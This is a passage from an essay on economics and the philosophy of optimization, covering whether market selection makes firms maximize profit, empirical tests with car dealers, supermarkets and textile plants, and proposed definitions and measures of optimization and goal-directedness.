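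In 1953 Milton Friedman made a much stronger claim, that in a wide range of circumstances firms behave as if they were maximizing their expected returns and knew everything they needed to know to do so. He compared them to an expert billiard player, who makes shots as if he had solved the equations for the paths of the balls. In his account, a firm may reach its decisions by calculation, habit or chance. If its behaviour happens to match what a maximizer would do, it prospers and expands, and otherwise it loses money and shrinks. Friedman called this process "natural selection" and used it as a reason to assume that firms maximize profit.

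*Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* points out that Alchian's version is much milder, because it implies only that firms will be relatively good. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, describe Stephen Enke's 1951 attempt to connect the two. Enke argued that in the long run active competition leaves only firms that come close to the best they could do, because the others don't earn enough to stay in business.

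### What selection among firms requires

*Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (Winter, 1964) examined what must be true for Friedman's argument to work. Some firms must already behave as maximizers would, since competition can't select a way of doing business that nobody has tried. Firms must also keep doing whatever made them profitable, and the profitable ones must grow.

Competition can spread good practices only if something in a firm plays the part that genes play in organisms. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter gave this part to routines, a firm's standard ways of making things, setting prices and looking for improvements. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* doubts that firms copy routines accurately enough. Firms vary and some fail, but a successful firm can't duplicate itself as a bacterium can.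 A company's new division may lack whatever made the original good. If firms did copy themselves accurately, the essay argues, the descendants of one superb company would by now have taken over industry after industry.

The link between profit and growth also determines how long selection takes. Suppose well-run firms produce 10% of an industry's output and their output grows 10% a year relative to everyone else's. They will produce 90% of the industry's output in about 46 years. If their relative growth is only 2% a year, because their owners spend most of the profits or don't want to run a larger company, it will take about 220 years.

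Bankruptcy gives very little guidance about particular decisions. *Evolution as Backstop* describes a hypothetical business whose managers make millions of decisions and learn only whether the company eventually fails, which is one bit of information. Suppose 1,024 firms each follow a different plan, and every ten years the worst half close. Singling out the best plan takes a century, or longer if a recession or a fire closes some firms with good plans.

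The argument can work when Winter's conditions hold. Blume and Easley describe a model by Nelson and Winter in which prices are fixed, every firm can use the same technology, and firms grow by reinvesting what they earn. One way of running a firm is always the most profitable, so the firms that use it eventually dominate.

In real markets, prices change as some firms grow and others shrink. As one kind of firm expands, it may lower the price of what it sells and raise the price of what it buys, so which kind is most profitable again depends on how common each kind is (frequency dependence). In a model that includes this effect, Blume and Easley found that only profit maximizers remain if the market reaches a steady state. But the market may never reach one, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones along the way.

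In *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, Schaffer describes another problem, which arises when firms are large enough to affect the price. Such a firm can give up some profit and reduce its competitors' profits by more. In the gravel example, suppose the first quarry increases its output from 30 tonnes to 40 while the second stays at 30. The price falls to $30. The first quarry's profit falls from $900 to $800, but the second's falls to $600. If the second quarry then switches to its most profitable output, now 25 tonnes, it earns $625 and the first earns $1,000. The first still isn't maximizing its profit, since it could earn about $1,056 by cutting its output to 32.5 tonnes. If the town's bank closes whichever quarry earns less, it will close the second, even though that quarry is maximizing its profit.

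### A cautious firm that outlives a maximizer

A profit maximizer may not be the best survivor, even when it has no competitors to hurt. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, study a firm whose earnings vary randomly. The firm adds its earnings to its capital, pays some of the money to its owners, and fails if the capital runs out. They define profit as the expected value of all future payments to the owners, discounted at the interest rate.

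Capital protects a firm against a run of losses, but each extra dollar protects it less than the one before. Above a certain level, the owners gain more by taking a dollar out than by leaving it in. A profit-maximizing firm therefore pays out everything above that level, and a long enough run of losses eventually uses up the rest. Dutta and Radner prove that such a firm is certain to fail and that its expected lifetime is finite.

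A firm that pays its owners a steady amount, less than it earns on average, can keep building up its capital. Its chance of never failing is:

chance of surviving forever = 1 − e^(−2(m − w)y / s)

Here m is the firm's average yearly earnings, w is what it pays out each year, y is its starting capital and s is the variance of its yearly earnings.

Suppose two firms each earn $1 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $2 million, and the interest rate is 10%. The formulas in Dutta and Radner's proof put the best upper limit on capital at about $5.7 million. Both firms start with that much capital. One maximizes profit, and the other pays its owners $800,000 a year for as long as it lasts.

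| | Profit maximizer | Cautious firm |
|---|---|---|
| Pays its owners | Everything above $5.7 million of capital | $800,000 a year |
| Present value of expected payments | $10 million | $6.4 million |
| Expected lifetime | About 28 years | Infinite |
| Chance of lasting a century | 2% | 47% |
| Chance of never failing | 0% | 44% |

The cautious firm is worth much less to its owners, but they still get back more than the $5.7 million they put in, so it may be able to attract investors. Dutta and Radner show that, if firms' opportunities differ enough in quality, investors' demands force only the weakest funded firms to maximize profit. The others can meet the going rate of return and still use part of their earnings for other purposes. The result fails if everyone can instantly copy the most productive firm, because investors would then have no reason to accept less than the maximum from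 any firm.

The result depends on what "profit" means. Dutta and Radner count only the money that owners receive. Nelson and Winter count earnings, and a firm that maximized its expected earnings would never pay its owners anything, which would help it survive. The result is also about the number of firms rather than their wealth. Dutta and Radner mention a related model in which cautious firms come to make up most of the population while the few remaining maximizers hold most of the wealth. Wealth would matter more for predicting an industry's total output.

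This would also take a long time to show up in an industry. If 100 firms of each kind opened every year under the conditions in the table, it would take about 56 years for the cautious firms that will never fail to outnumber the maximizers. Few industries stay the same for that long. A cautious firm with a lot of cash may also attract a takeover, and Dutta and Radner left takeovers out of their model.

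Something similar happens with repeated bets. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a bookmaker pays even odds. Betting everything on heads each time maximizes expected wealth, but more than 99% of people who do it are broke after ten tosses. The Kelly rule maximizes the long-run growth rate of wealth by betting 20% of current wealth on heads each time. Blume and Easley report that in some asset markets, too, rational investors can lose out to investors whose rules have no justification except that they make wealth grow faster.

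### How close do firms get?

We can test whether a firm maximizes profit if we know what its alternatives would have earned. Ali Hortaçsu and Steven Puller did this for electricity companies in *Understanding Strategic Bidding in Multi-Unit Auctions* (2008). In the Texas spot market, each company submitted a schedule for every hour of how much power it would supply at each price. Hortaçsu and Puller used the companies' bids and the costs of running their power stations to calculate the most profitable schedule for each company, then compared it with the one the company submitted. Companies with a lot of power to sell came close to the best schedule. Smaller ones asked for price increases that were much too large before they would supply more, so they missed many profitable sales.

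Working out a good schedule takes skilled staff, and a company with little to sell may not earn back their salaries. Once we count that cost, a small company may make the most profit by ignoring the best schedule. But a model that explains every mistake by adding a cost of avoiding it has the same weakness as the wasp models in which biologists added constraints until the predictions matched the data, so we need separate evidence for the cost.

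In *Competition and Anomalies Redux*, Huffman, Pierce and colleagues (2026) studied a much simpler decision. From 2017 to 2019, a large US car manufacturer offered its dealers a choice of two bonus contracts each year. The higher contract cost $40,000 to join and the lower one $20,000. In 2018 and 2019, the higher contract's bonuses were also exactly double. A dealer whose sales would earn $50,000 in bonuses under the lower contract would net $30,000 from it, or $60,000 from the higher one. A dealer whose bonuses wouldn't cover the fee would do better to join neither. The lower contract was therefore never the most profitable choice in those years, though a dealer who wanted to limit possible losses might have had reason to pick it.

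The data cover 4,170 dealerships. They could have earned more with another choice in 20% of the years they took part, and the average loss was $18,453. Most of these dealers were too cautious. The higher contract would have been best in about 12% of all the years dealerships took part, and staying out would have been best in about 7%.

These figures are calculated with hindsight, but a dealer can't know next year's sales. Huffman and colleagues therefore calculated what sales the mistaken dealers would have had to expect for their choices to make sense. The typical dealer who lost between $50,000 and $60,000 by taking the lower contract would have had to expect sales to fall by more than 27%. Falls that large happened in fewer than 5% of dealer-years. A few dealers may have had private reasons for pessimism, but there are too many cases for that to explain them all.

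The size of the stakes mattered here too. Dealers almost always chose the higher contract when it was worth at least $100,000 more than the lower one, but around half still chose it when the lower one was worth about $20,000 more.

Large stakes don't guarantee that firms maximize profit, however. In *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains* (2019), Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow found that most US food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charge nearly the same prices in all their stores, although customers in some places are much more sensitive to price than in others. They estimated how demand at each store responds to price, calculated the most profitable prices, and estimated that the median chain gives up $16 million of profit a year by not charging them. People in the industry often attributed uniform pricing to managers' inertia and worries about the chain's image. If customers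 would resent different prices, part of the $16 million isn't a loss.

The profit-maximization model predicts fairly well which chains will have higher average prices, but it predicts badly how one chain's prices will vary from town to town.

A chain can lose much more than a car dealer without noticing, probably because it has no record of the loss. A dealer can calculate from last year's sales what the other contract would have paid, but a chain that has always charged the same price everywhere has no data on what happens when prices differ between stores.

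### When the old answer stops working

Shoppers pay too much attention to the first digit of a price, so 4.99 seems noticeably cheaper than 5.00. Israeli supermarkets seemed to understand this. BFI's *Firms Have Partial Knowledge* (2025), a research brief on work by the economist Avner Strulov-Shlain, reports that about 45% of the supermarkets' prices ended in 99 and almost none ended in 00. Then a reform required them to round prices to the nearest 10 agorot (0.10 shekels), which ruled out prices such as 4.99.

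A supermarket that understood why prices ending in 99 had worked should have switched to endings of 90, which keep the lower first digit. About 40% of prices did move to 90, but 20% moved to 00. The move to 00 was expensive, because going from 4.99 to 5.00 reduced demand by 5% to 9%, while at a margin of one shekel per item, the extra hundredth of a shekel raises the profit on each sale by only 1%.

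The supermarkets' old prices matched those a profit-maximizing firm would set, but when conditions changed, some stores kept following habits that no longer worked. Chicago Booth's *A Lesson from Israel About Postpenny Pricing* reports Strulov-Shlain's conclusion that firms set prices using rules of thumb and incomplete models of their customers. The supermarkets' knowledge improved over time, and he suggests that firms should experiment before a change in the law forces them to.

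An experiment in India showed how much managers may not know about their own factories. For *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Nicholas Bloom and co-authors gave large textile companies near Mumbai free advice from an international consulting firm. All the plants received a month of diagnosis, and a randomly chosen group received four more months of help in adopting ordinary practices such as recording defects, maintaining machines on a schedule and tracking stock. Productivity in that group rose by 17% in the first year compared with the other plants. Within three years, the companies that received the extra help had also opened more plants.

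These practices were common in other countries, and they paid for themselves. Bloom and co-authors concluded that the owners mainly lacked information. Some had never heard of the practices, and others didn't believe the practices would increase profits. This is stronger evidence than the dealers' mistakes or the retailers' prices, because the comparison plants show what would have happened without the advice. However, the trial involved only 20 plants, including the comparison plants, in a single industry.

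When the researchers returned in 2017, the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, often because a manager had left or the directors were too busy, but they were still clearly better managed than the comparison plants. Many of the practices had spread to other plants owned by the same companies, but few had spread to other companies. This is mixed evidence for Winter's argument, because routines can last for years and spread within a firm, but they also decay, and good ones don't necessarily reach competitors.

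### Does competition close bad firms or improve them?

Producers in the same industry differ widely in productivity, which suggests that competition does not quickly remove inefficient ones. Chad Syverson's survey *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) reports that within a narrowly defined US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much as one at the 10th from the same measured inputs. In China and India, the ratio is more than five to one. Some of the gap may come from things that are hard to measure, such as product quality or worker skill.

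The survey also reports that more productive plants are more likely to survive. So selection works in the direction Alchian described, but it leaves plants of very different productivity operating side by side for a long time. In the Indian textile industry, Bloom and co-authors found that owners were reluctant to let anyone outside the family run a plant. A well-managed company could therefore expand only as far as the owners had time or relatives to supervise it, and badly managed companies kept their customers.

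A firm's size may also protect it. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes work by the sociologist William Barnett on large organizations that survive because of advantages unrelated to how well they compete. Small organizations lack this protection, so the ones that survive tend to be strong competitors. Barnett predicted that large survivors would be weaker competitors than small ones, and found that they were. An economist who inferred efficiency from survival would mistake these weaker competitors for efficient firms.

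Data on the car dealers show how competition improves decisions. Dealers chose the wrong contract about 23% of the time in the least competitive local markets, compared with about 12% in the most competitive. Individual dealers also tended to choose worse when their local market became less competitive, although this result was statistically significant for only two of the four measures of competition.

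Competition in this market seems to have worked by making managers more attentive rather than by closing the dealers that made mistakes. If closures explained the effect, it should have disappeared when Huffman and colleagues removed the 461 dealerships that closed during the three years, but it was almost unchanged. They also found no clear relationship between competition and closures. Three years is too short to rule out a slower effect from closures, and losing $18,000 is unlikely to bankrupt a dealership that sells 60 vehicles a month.

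Competition didn't remove all the mistakes. In the most competitive quarter of the data, dealers still made the wrong choice 17% of the time, counting both decisions to join and choices of contract. Those mistakes cost about as much as mistakes in the rest of the data.

### Are predictions all that matter?

Friedman argued that we should judge a theory by its predictions and not by whether its assumptions are realistic. On this view, Hall and Hitch's interviews don't refute profit maximization, because a manager who describes a rule of thumb may still charge the most profitable price. This is a fair answer to the complaint that supermarket managers don't solve equations to set prices, but it also means that the model has to predict those prices correctly.

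The assumption that firms maximize profit predicts some decisions better than others. It correctly predicts which contract a car dealer will choose about 80% of the time, and nearly always when $100,000 is at stake. It fails for a fifth of Israeli supermarket prices after the reform, and for how retail chains set prices in different towns. It also wrongly implies that free advice about defects and maintenance was worth little to Indian textile companies, since profit-maximizing owners would already have adopted any profitable practice.

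Friedman argued that mixed results like these are no reason to reject a theory, but that the theory must include an account of where it works. For example, the formula for a body falling in a vacuum works well for a heavy ball dropped from a roof and very badly for a feather. The evidence suggests assuming that firms maximize profit when a decision involves a lot of money, the firm repeats it often, and managers can see what the alternatives would have earned. A large electricity company bidding every hour meets all three conditions, while a firm choosing how to organize its factories may meet only the first.

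The model is also better at predicting the direction of a change than the exact choice. Car dealers became more likely to choose the higher contract as its advantage grew, even though many chose wrongly near the point where the two were equal. A regulator can often rely on the model to predict whether a tax will raise a price. Finding out how firms set prices now is a better way to predict the exact new price, or what firms will do in the first months after an unfamiliar rule takes effect.

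Friedman's appeal to natural selection is harder to defend as a reason to trust the profit-maximization model before testing it. Selection among firms can take decades, it may favour caution or spite over profit maximization, and it has left very unequal plants in the same industries. Over a few years, managers are mostly responsible for good decisions, though competition gives them a reason to look for mistakes. Over longer periods, competition also moves business towards more productive firms. Despite competition, the Indian textile companies did not keep proper records of their defects until consultants taught them to, which took five months.

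## Whether a definition that fits everything is too broad

The claim that firms, fires or falling stones maximize something can't be wrong, so anyone who calls a process an optimizer has to say what would show that it isn't one. The claim that firms maximize profit, for example, can be checked against their prices, and it turned out to be wrong for a fifth of those at the Israeli supermarkets.

### Is a misfit a good sign?

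Forest fires didn't fit a model based on outputs, and Altair considered this a flaw in the model. The commenter who argued with Altair in 2012 thought it was a good sign, because a concept that fitted everything would be too broad.

The commenter and Altair agreed that if the output model is right, forest fires are not optimization processes. The commenter trusted the model and concluded that fires don't qualify. Altair was more confident that fires qualify than that the model is right, and so rejected the model. Logic alone doesn't settle which judgment to give up, but we would lose very little by no longer calling fires optimization processes, because fire scientists don't rely on the label, whereas rejecting the output model would leave us without a sensible way to score decisions such as a factory's choice of schedule.

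The misfit isn't a good sign in itself, because it shows only that the model excludes something, not that it excludes the right things. A definition that covered only chess programs would also exclude fires, but it would exclude natural selection too, which the commenter wanted to keep.

Failure to fit one model also doesn't show that no model fits. Nobody can list a fire's possible outputs, but the minimum-travel-time model requires no such list and still treats the fire's arrival as the solution to an optimization problem. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) similarly ask whether a goal that resists measurement in a formal model is absent or the model is inadequate. They think a failed measurement may be evidence against the model.

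A very broad definition of optimization might be acceptable if it came with a measure that gave different things different scores. Every object has a mass, for example, and it is still useful to know that a parcel weighs 3 kilograms. Without such a measure, the definition would only be a yes-or-no label, and a label that applies to everything can't help us tell things apart.

### Every history maximizes something

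For any system, we can define an objective U that gives its actual history, meaning its complete sequence of states, a score of 1 and every other possible history a score of 0. The system maximizes U, because no other history scores as high. The proof uses no facts about the particular system, so it works equally well for a fire, a firm or a stone.

The definition even fits the cycling populations that Yudkowsky said nobody could interpret as optimizing. No ranking of a population's states can keep rising through a full cycle, but U ranks whole histories, so it can rank a cyclic history highest.

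In *Draft: Detecting optimization*, Altair discusses how this paradox arises for measures in bits. Ranking a system's final state above all others gives even a random result a high score, as it did for the patterns of burnt cells. In a continuous system, a single exact state usually has probability zero, so the score is infinite. Dovetail's page *Defining optimization* lists the paradox as a difficult case. Dovetail doesn't consider it a serious challenge, but accepts that a good definition has to resolve it.

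U is the most extreme kind of post hoc objective, because writing it down requires knowing the whole history. The proof shows that we learn nothing from knowing only that a process maximizes some objective. It does not show whether some objectives are better than others, and the proposed remedies are all ways to identify the better ones.

### Paying for the choice of objective

The simplest remedy is to fix the objective in advance. Someone who tosses a coin 20 times has about one chance in a million of getting a sequence they named beforehand, but they can always name the sequence correctly afterwards.

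In an intermediate case, an analyst writes down 1,024 objectives beforehand and later reports only the one that fits best. For any single objective, the chance of scoring at least b bits under the baseline is at most 1 in 2^b, so the chance that at least one of the 1,024 scores that well is at most 1,024 / 2^b. A best score of 10 bits is therefore no evidence, and a fair procedure would subtract 10 bits from the reported score.

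Forest fires still count as optimization processes if the objective must be fixed in advance, because anyone who has seen a few fires can write down "burnt ground" before the next one starts. But a stone also counts, since "lying where it was yesterday" is just as easy to predict. Fixing the objective in advance therefore rules out U but still allows trivial objectives.

Altair's remedy is to favour hypotheses with short descriptions, which he illustrates with coins. Suppose one coin in 10,000 always lands heads. Twenty heads in a row are about a million times more likely from such a coin than from a fair one, so seeing them should raise the odds that the coin is rigged to about 105 to 1. Now suppose the twenty tosses give a jumbled sequence instead. A coin rigged to produce exactly that sequence would explain it perfectly, but a coin could be rigged to produce any of about a million sequences.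 If one coin in 10,000 is rigged and each sequence is equally likely to be the chosen one, the odds stay at about 10,000 to 1 against the coin being rigged.

Altair uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result, to decide which patterns to favor in advance. The binary digits of pi look random, for example, but a short program can print them. Someone who recognized them in a series of coin tosses would stop believing the coin was fair.

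On a map of 100 cells, "every cell burnt" is a very short description, so a fire that burns everything keeps most of its 100 bits against the coin-toss baseline. An irregular burn may take about 100 bits to describe, which leaves it a score of about zero. But "no cell burnt" is just as short as "every cell burnt", so an untouched forest scores as high as a completely burnt one. One of Altair's readers asked whether optimization on this account simply means being non-random. Altair answered that he had been thinking of whether a program can compress the state losslessly. That test distinguishes patterns from chance, but crystals and empty car parks also have patterns.

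A simplicity test also depends on whether we describe the final state or the objective. A car takes far longer to describe than a solid block of steel of the same weight, so a test for simple final states would favour the block. The car's objective, such as "carries a driver safely", may still have a short description. Altair expects real optimizers to have short objectives, because an objective stored inside an optimizer has to be smaller than the system it is part of. This is a good argument about a firm with a written budget, but it doesn't apply to natural selection or forest fires, which have no stored objective.

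Altair began to extend the method from single states to whole trajectories in *draft inferring minimizers*. The draft distinguishes orderings that have a least element from those that don't. For example, 0 is the least integer when we order the integers by absolute value, but there is no least integer in the usual order. The draft ends before giving a procedure for either kind. A burnt forest is an end point, like a least element, while a firm's profit has no upper limit to look for in the data.

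An observer also has to decide when to score the system. *some problems with ordinal optimization frame* notes that an ordering of states gives us few ways to score a whole trajectory. We could use its best, worst or median moment, and that choice is another free parameter. A forest that burns in August is black in September and may be green again a century later. Dovetail allows for this by saying that optimization can be temporary. But an analyst who picks the date after looking at the forest should be penalized for that choice as well.

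### Different conditions and different targets

Another remedy is to require correct predictions under changed conditions. U fails this test. If the wind had turned, h* would have been impossible, and U scores all the remaining histories 0, so it doesn't predict which of them would have happened.

The test gives different results for two objectives that could be assigned to a fire. "Reach each place as early as possible" passes because it correctly predicts the fire's new route when a crew clears a gap in the grass. "Burn as much forest as possible" fails because it predicts that a fire will delay spreading until the afternoon wind, which fires don't do. The test is therefore good for telling which objective fits a system, but less good for telling which systems are optimizers, since a physical account of how flames spread makes the same correct predictions about the gap.

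The last remedy is to require that the system be easy to retarget. Flint's definition has no such requirement and counts a system as optimizing if it moves from a broad basin to a small target. A LessWrong user who proposed a retargeting definition objected that Flint's covers far too much. Under Flint's definition, a toaster left on would count as optimizing for burnt toast, because it moves towards that state from many starting arrangements of the bread. An animal starving in a place without food would count as optimizing for thinness, even while it searched for something to eat, because it moves towards having no body fat.

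Under the user's definition, something is an optimizer if we can describe a change that would make it do very well on a different objective, and that description is much shorter than a description of a suitable system from scratch. This has to hold for a wide range of objectives. A toaster doesn't qualify, because having one is almost no help in specifying a machine that makes paperclips. Changing which creatures reproduce changes what evolves, so evolution is an optimizer under this definition.

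Fire does not pass the test, although a short description can redirect it. "Wind from the east" sends the flames to a different part of the forest, but changing the wind gives only a narrow range of targets, all of them burnt ground downwind. To make a fire burn an arbitrary pattern on the map of 100 cells, a crew would need a list of which cells to soak, and that list is as long as a description of the pattern itself.

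A sheep farmer can make large changes to a flock with a short instruction. A new rule for which lambs to keep will, over many generations, alter udders, appetites and hormones in ways the farmer could never have specified. Similarly, the owners of a firm can replace a bonus for profit with a bonus for sales and leave the staff to work out how to sell more.

Another LessWrong user objected that a chess program full of hand-written chess rules seems to be an optimizer but would be hard to convert to draughts. The proposer replied that the program's search procedure would still be useful in a program for something else. That is a fair answer for programs that search, but the definition excludes any program that doesn't, however well it plays. It may therefore be a better test of generality than of optimization.

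*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a formal version of the idea. It treats a decision procedure as having settings, θ, and writes p(X | θ) for the probability that the procedure chooses an outcome in the set X. Retargetability concerns how p changes when someone changes the settings. A firm's settings might be its bonus scheme, but a fire's would have to be the fuel, wind and slope, which most people regard as the fire's surroundings.

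### Should we accept dull optimizers?

Dovetail's *Defining optimization* concedes that most proposed definitions cover any system with an attractor, which Flint calls a target set. It also concedes that very simple systems of this kind are poor examples, because people are interested in optimization when it is surprising or impressive. Dovetail chooses to "bite this bullet" and accept a broad definition that counts attractors as optimizers, with agents as the more interesting class. The field is unsettled, and Altair, in *About this wiki*, asks readers to take Dovetail's statements about optimization as opinion.

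Broad classes are common in science. Biologists put yeast and whales in one group because their cells have nuclei, and they have learned a lot about how animal cells divide from experiments on yeast. Altair similarly hopes that a general theory of optimization will come first and that an account of what is special about agents can be built on it.

A broad class is worth having if useful results hold for all its members. Flint notes in *The ground of optimization* that an optimizing system in his sense is what mathematicians call a dynamical system with one or more attractors. There are many useful results about attractors, but mathematicians already had them, and renaming the systems doesn't produce new ones. Dovetail's *Order-theoretic optimization* assumes even less, only an ordering of states. That is enough to say that a trajectory goes up the ordering, but comparing how strongly two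 trajectories optimize typically requires something more, such as a probability measure.

The main danger of the broad definition is that people will expect simple optimizers to behave like agents. Someone who hears that fires are optimizers may expect a fire to save its fuel for a better moment. Dovetail's definition gives no reason to expect this, since it requires only that a system move up some ordering of states. A fire, a population with constant fitness and a firm that keeps returning to its best price all qualify.

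### Universes and embers

In *Cosmological Natural Selection and the Purpose of the Universe* (2013), the evolutionary biologist Andy Gardner and the physicist Joseph Conlon applied the mathematics that biologists use for adaptation in organisms to whole universes. They formalized an idea from the physicist Lee Smolin, who had suggested that each black hole gives rise to a new universe, which inherits its parent's physical constants with small changes. Universes whose constants favour black holes would then leave more descendants.

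Gardner and Conlon put universes into the Price equation, with black holes in place of offspring. Suppose half of the universes have three black holes each and half have one. Three quarters of the next generation then descend from the first half, as in an asexual population where half the members leave three offspring and half leave one. Gardner and Conlon also wrote down an optimization problem in which the options are the possible combinations of a universe's traits, such as its physical constants, and the objective is the number of black holes.

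They then proved six links between the equation and the problem, modelling these links on Grafen's theorems about organisms. They concluded that this kind of selection acts as if its objective were to make black holes.

They acknowledge that there is no evidence for a population of universes, and that physicists know of no mechanism by which constants would change from parent to daughter universe. They also write that "we make no claim" that such selection is important in shaping universes.

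The exercise does show that death and competition are not essential to selection, however important they are in biology. Critics had called Smolin's analogy weak because universes don't die or compete for resources, but the Price equation requires neither.

The Price equation also fits forest fires that start new fires with their embers. Suppose half the fires burn in heavy fuel, with an intensity of 10 on some scale, and each starts three new fires. The other half burn in light fuel, with an intensity of 2, and each starts one. The average intensity is 6. Weighted by the number of new fires, it is (3 × 10 + 1 × 2) / 4 = 8, so the equation's selection term is +2. But the embers land at random, so the new fires again have an average intensity of 6. The other term, for the change from parent to offspring, is −2, and the total change is zero.

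Gardner and Conlon's proofs would also hold for these fires, with "new fires" in place of "black holes", because the proofs concern only the selection term. We could then say that a fire's objective is to start more fires, but fires would never get better at it, even over many generations. The formalism is useful because it separates the effects of selection and inheritance, but a proof that selection has a formal objective doesn't show whether anything will come to look designed for that objective.

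To find that out, we have to study how embers, genes or universes pass on their traits. Smolin's idea can be tested for a similar reason. Combined with some physics, it implies a fairly specific upper limit on the mass of neutron stars, and astronomers can look for heavier ones.

### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to accept that a description can fit everything. He distinguished two ways of predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, we use its make-up and the laws of physics. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. We can take either stance towards anything, but one usually works better than the other.

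In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett argued that a pattern is real if it lets someone describe the data more briefly than by listing them piece by piece, even if the description contains some errors. On this view, goals are more than a matter of taste, though two people may prefer different patterns in the same data, one simpler and one more accurate, without either being mistaken. LessWrong's current definition of optimization as a viewpoint is close to this position.

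In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) calculated which stance better fits a system, treating it as a device or as an agent. They tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle follows a lookup table that gives its next move from its last move and whatever is in front of it. Described as an agent, it heads for one of the balloons by the fastest route, with some rate of mistakes. They gave the two kinds of description equal prior probability, then used Bayes' rule to see which better explained the triangle's moves. The accompanying table gives the odds implied by their results.

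| What the triangle did | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon it could have reached in 36 | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The slow journey is stronger evidence for an agent than the direct one, because the balloon it ended at was hard to reach and a simple table would rarely have led the triangle there. The result also depends on which hypotheses the observer considers. In another run, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards another. It was overwhelmingly likely to be an agent if the hypotheses allowed agents to change goals, and a device otherwise.

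Orseau and colleagues also discuss three of Dennett's examples. If we say a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws are simpler. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating below 20 degrees" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. For the network in the Go program AlphaGo, "it wants to win" is much shorter than a mechanical description, which is an enormous list of numbers.

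By this standard, a forest fire is at best like the thermostat. "Flames spread to dry fuel at these speeds" and "the fire reaches each place as early as possible, given these speeds" are about equally long and predict the same spread. Describing the fire as trying to burn the whole forest is worse, because we would have to add a correction every time it burned something too soon for that goal.

Selection with constant fitness is also a borderline case, since "fitter types leave more offspring" is as short as "the population seeks the fittest type". The intentional stance is most useful for predicting what the firm does. Nobody could predict a car dealership's choice of contract from the physics of its staff, but "it wants profit, and gets this wrong about a fifth of the time" is short and fairly accurate.

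### Scoring a mouse, a habit and a fire

Some researchers want a score rather than the verdict that comes from comparing two stances. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* gives the example of a mouse that must go left or right to reach some cheese, which is equally likely to be on either side. The mouse's score is how much better we predict its moves by assuming that it wants the cheese, with whatever level of skill fits best, than by guessing at random. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), and one that goes to it 80% of the time scores 0.19.

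The score doesn't change if we multiply all the utilities by ten, and it is zero if the mouse can't affect whether it gets the cheese. It is also lower when the goal is easier to reach. In a simulated grid with a cliff, enlarging the area that counted as the goal lowered the scores of the best policies, because more policies then did well. For the same reason, burning down a forest that would have burned anyway is poor evidence of a goal.

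Trivial objectives are a problem here too. If the objective can refer to the system's own actions, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because we can always define the objective as doing exactly what the system did. The proposed solution is to score the system only on outcomes, such as where the cheese ends up.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) instead compares how likely a policy is under a more goal-directed way of generating policies and a less goal-directed one. Suppose a mouse makes two moves along a row. If it moves at random, each of its four possible paths has a probability of 1/4. If we instead choose one of the three possible end squares at random as its goal, the two straight paths have a probability of 1/3 each, and the two that return to the start have 1/6 each. Dividing the second probability by the first gives a score of 4/3 for going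 straight and 2/3 for doubling back. Every path serves some goal, but the straight paths are more likely when the mouse has a goal. A ball rolling along the row would also score 4/3.

A modeller can also give a fire the maximum score. Suppose a spark lands between a wet patch of ground and a dry one, with the dry patch equally likely to be on either side. The modeller treats the direction of spread as a decision and the area burnt as the target. The fire always spreads into the dry patch, so it scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* warns that its scores depend heavily on the choice of variables, as they do here.

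A mouse acting from habit can also score as well as one that responds to smell. Suppose the cheese is on the right 80% of the time, and a mouse always turns right without smelling anything. It scores 0.19, the same as a mouse that follows its nose and makes a mistake one time in five. Their scores differ only when conditions change. If we start putting the cheese on each side equally often, the habitual mouse drops to zero and the other still scores 0.19.

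### What if its actions had other effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. Its example is a firm, which would probably charge a different price if it found out that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

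They think Orseau and colleagues' approach could wrongly classify the rock as an agent, because the approach is based only on what a system actually does. They also point out that when the behaviour is a single yes-or-no choice, no description can be shorter than the behaviour itself.

Their own example is a mouse on ice, with cheese on the right nine times out of ten. The mouse ends up on the side it chose three times out of four and otherwise slips to the other side, so going right gets it the cheese 70% of the time. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips the wrong way three times out of four, it should set off to the left, which again gives it a 70% chance. A mouse that learns to do this is responding to the effects of its actions, unlike one that keeps heading towards the usual place for cheese.

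Timing matters in this test because a system needs a chance to learn about the change. A thermostat fails if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, since it will still switch the heater on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent.

This test fits natural selection well. A fig wasp that always lays ten sons first won't change her habit when an injury leaves her with only 25 eggs. But if such injuries were common for thousands of generations, wasps with a better rule might spread. The lineage together with selection may therefore pass the test even though the individual wasp fails it. However, the test works best when behaviour settles after each change, and the side-blotched lizards' colours may never settle.

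Timing matters in the same way for firms, as Israeli supermarkets show. When the reform changed the effect a price ending could have, some stores adapted at once and others switched to endings that lost them customers. A researcher who applied the test in the first month would have found fewer agents than one who waited a few years.

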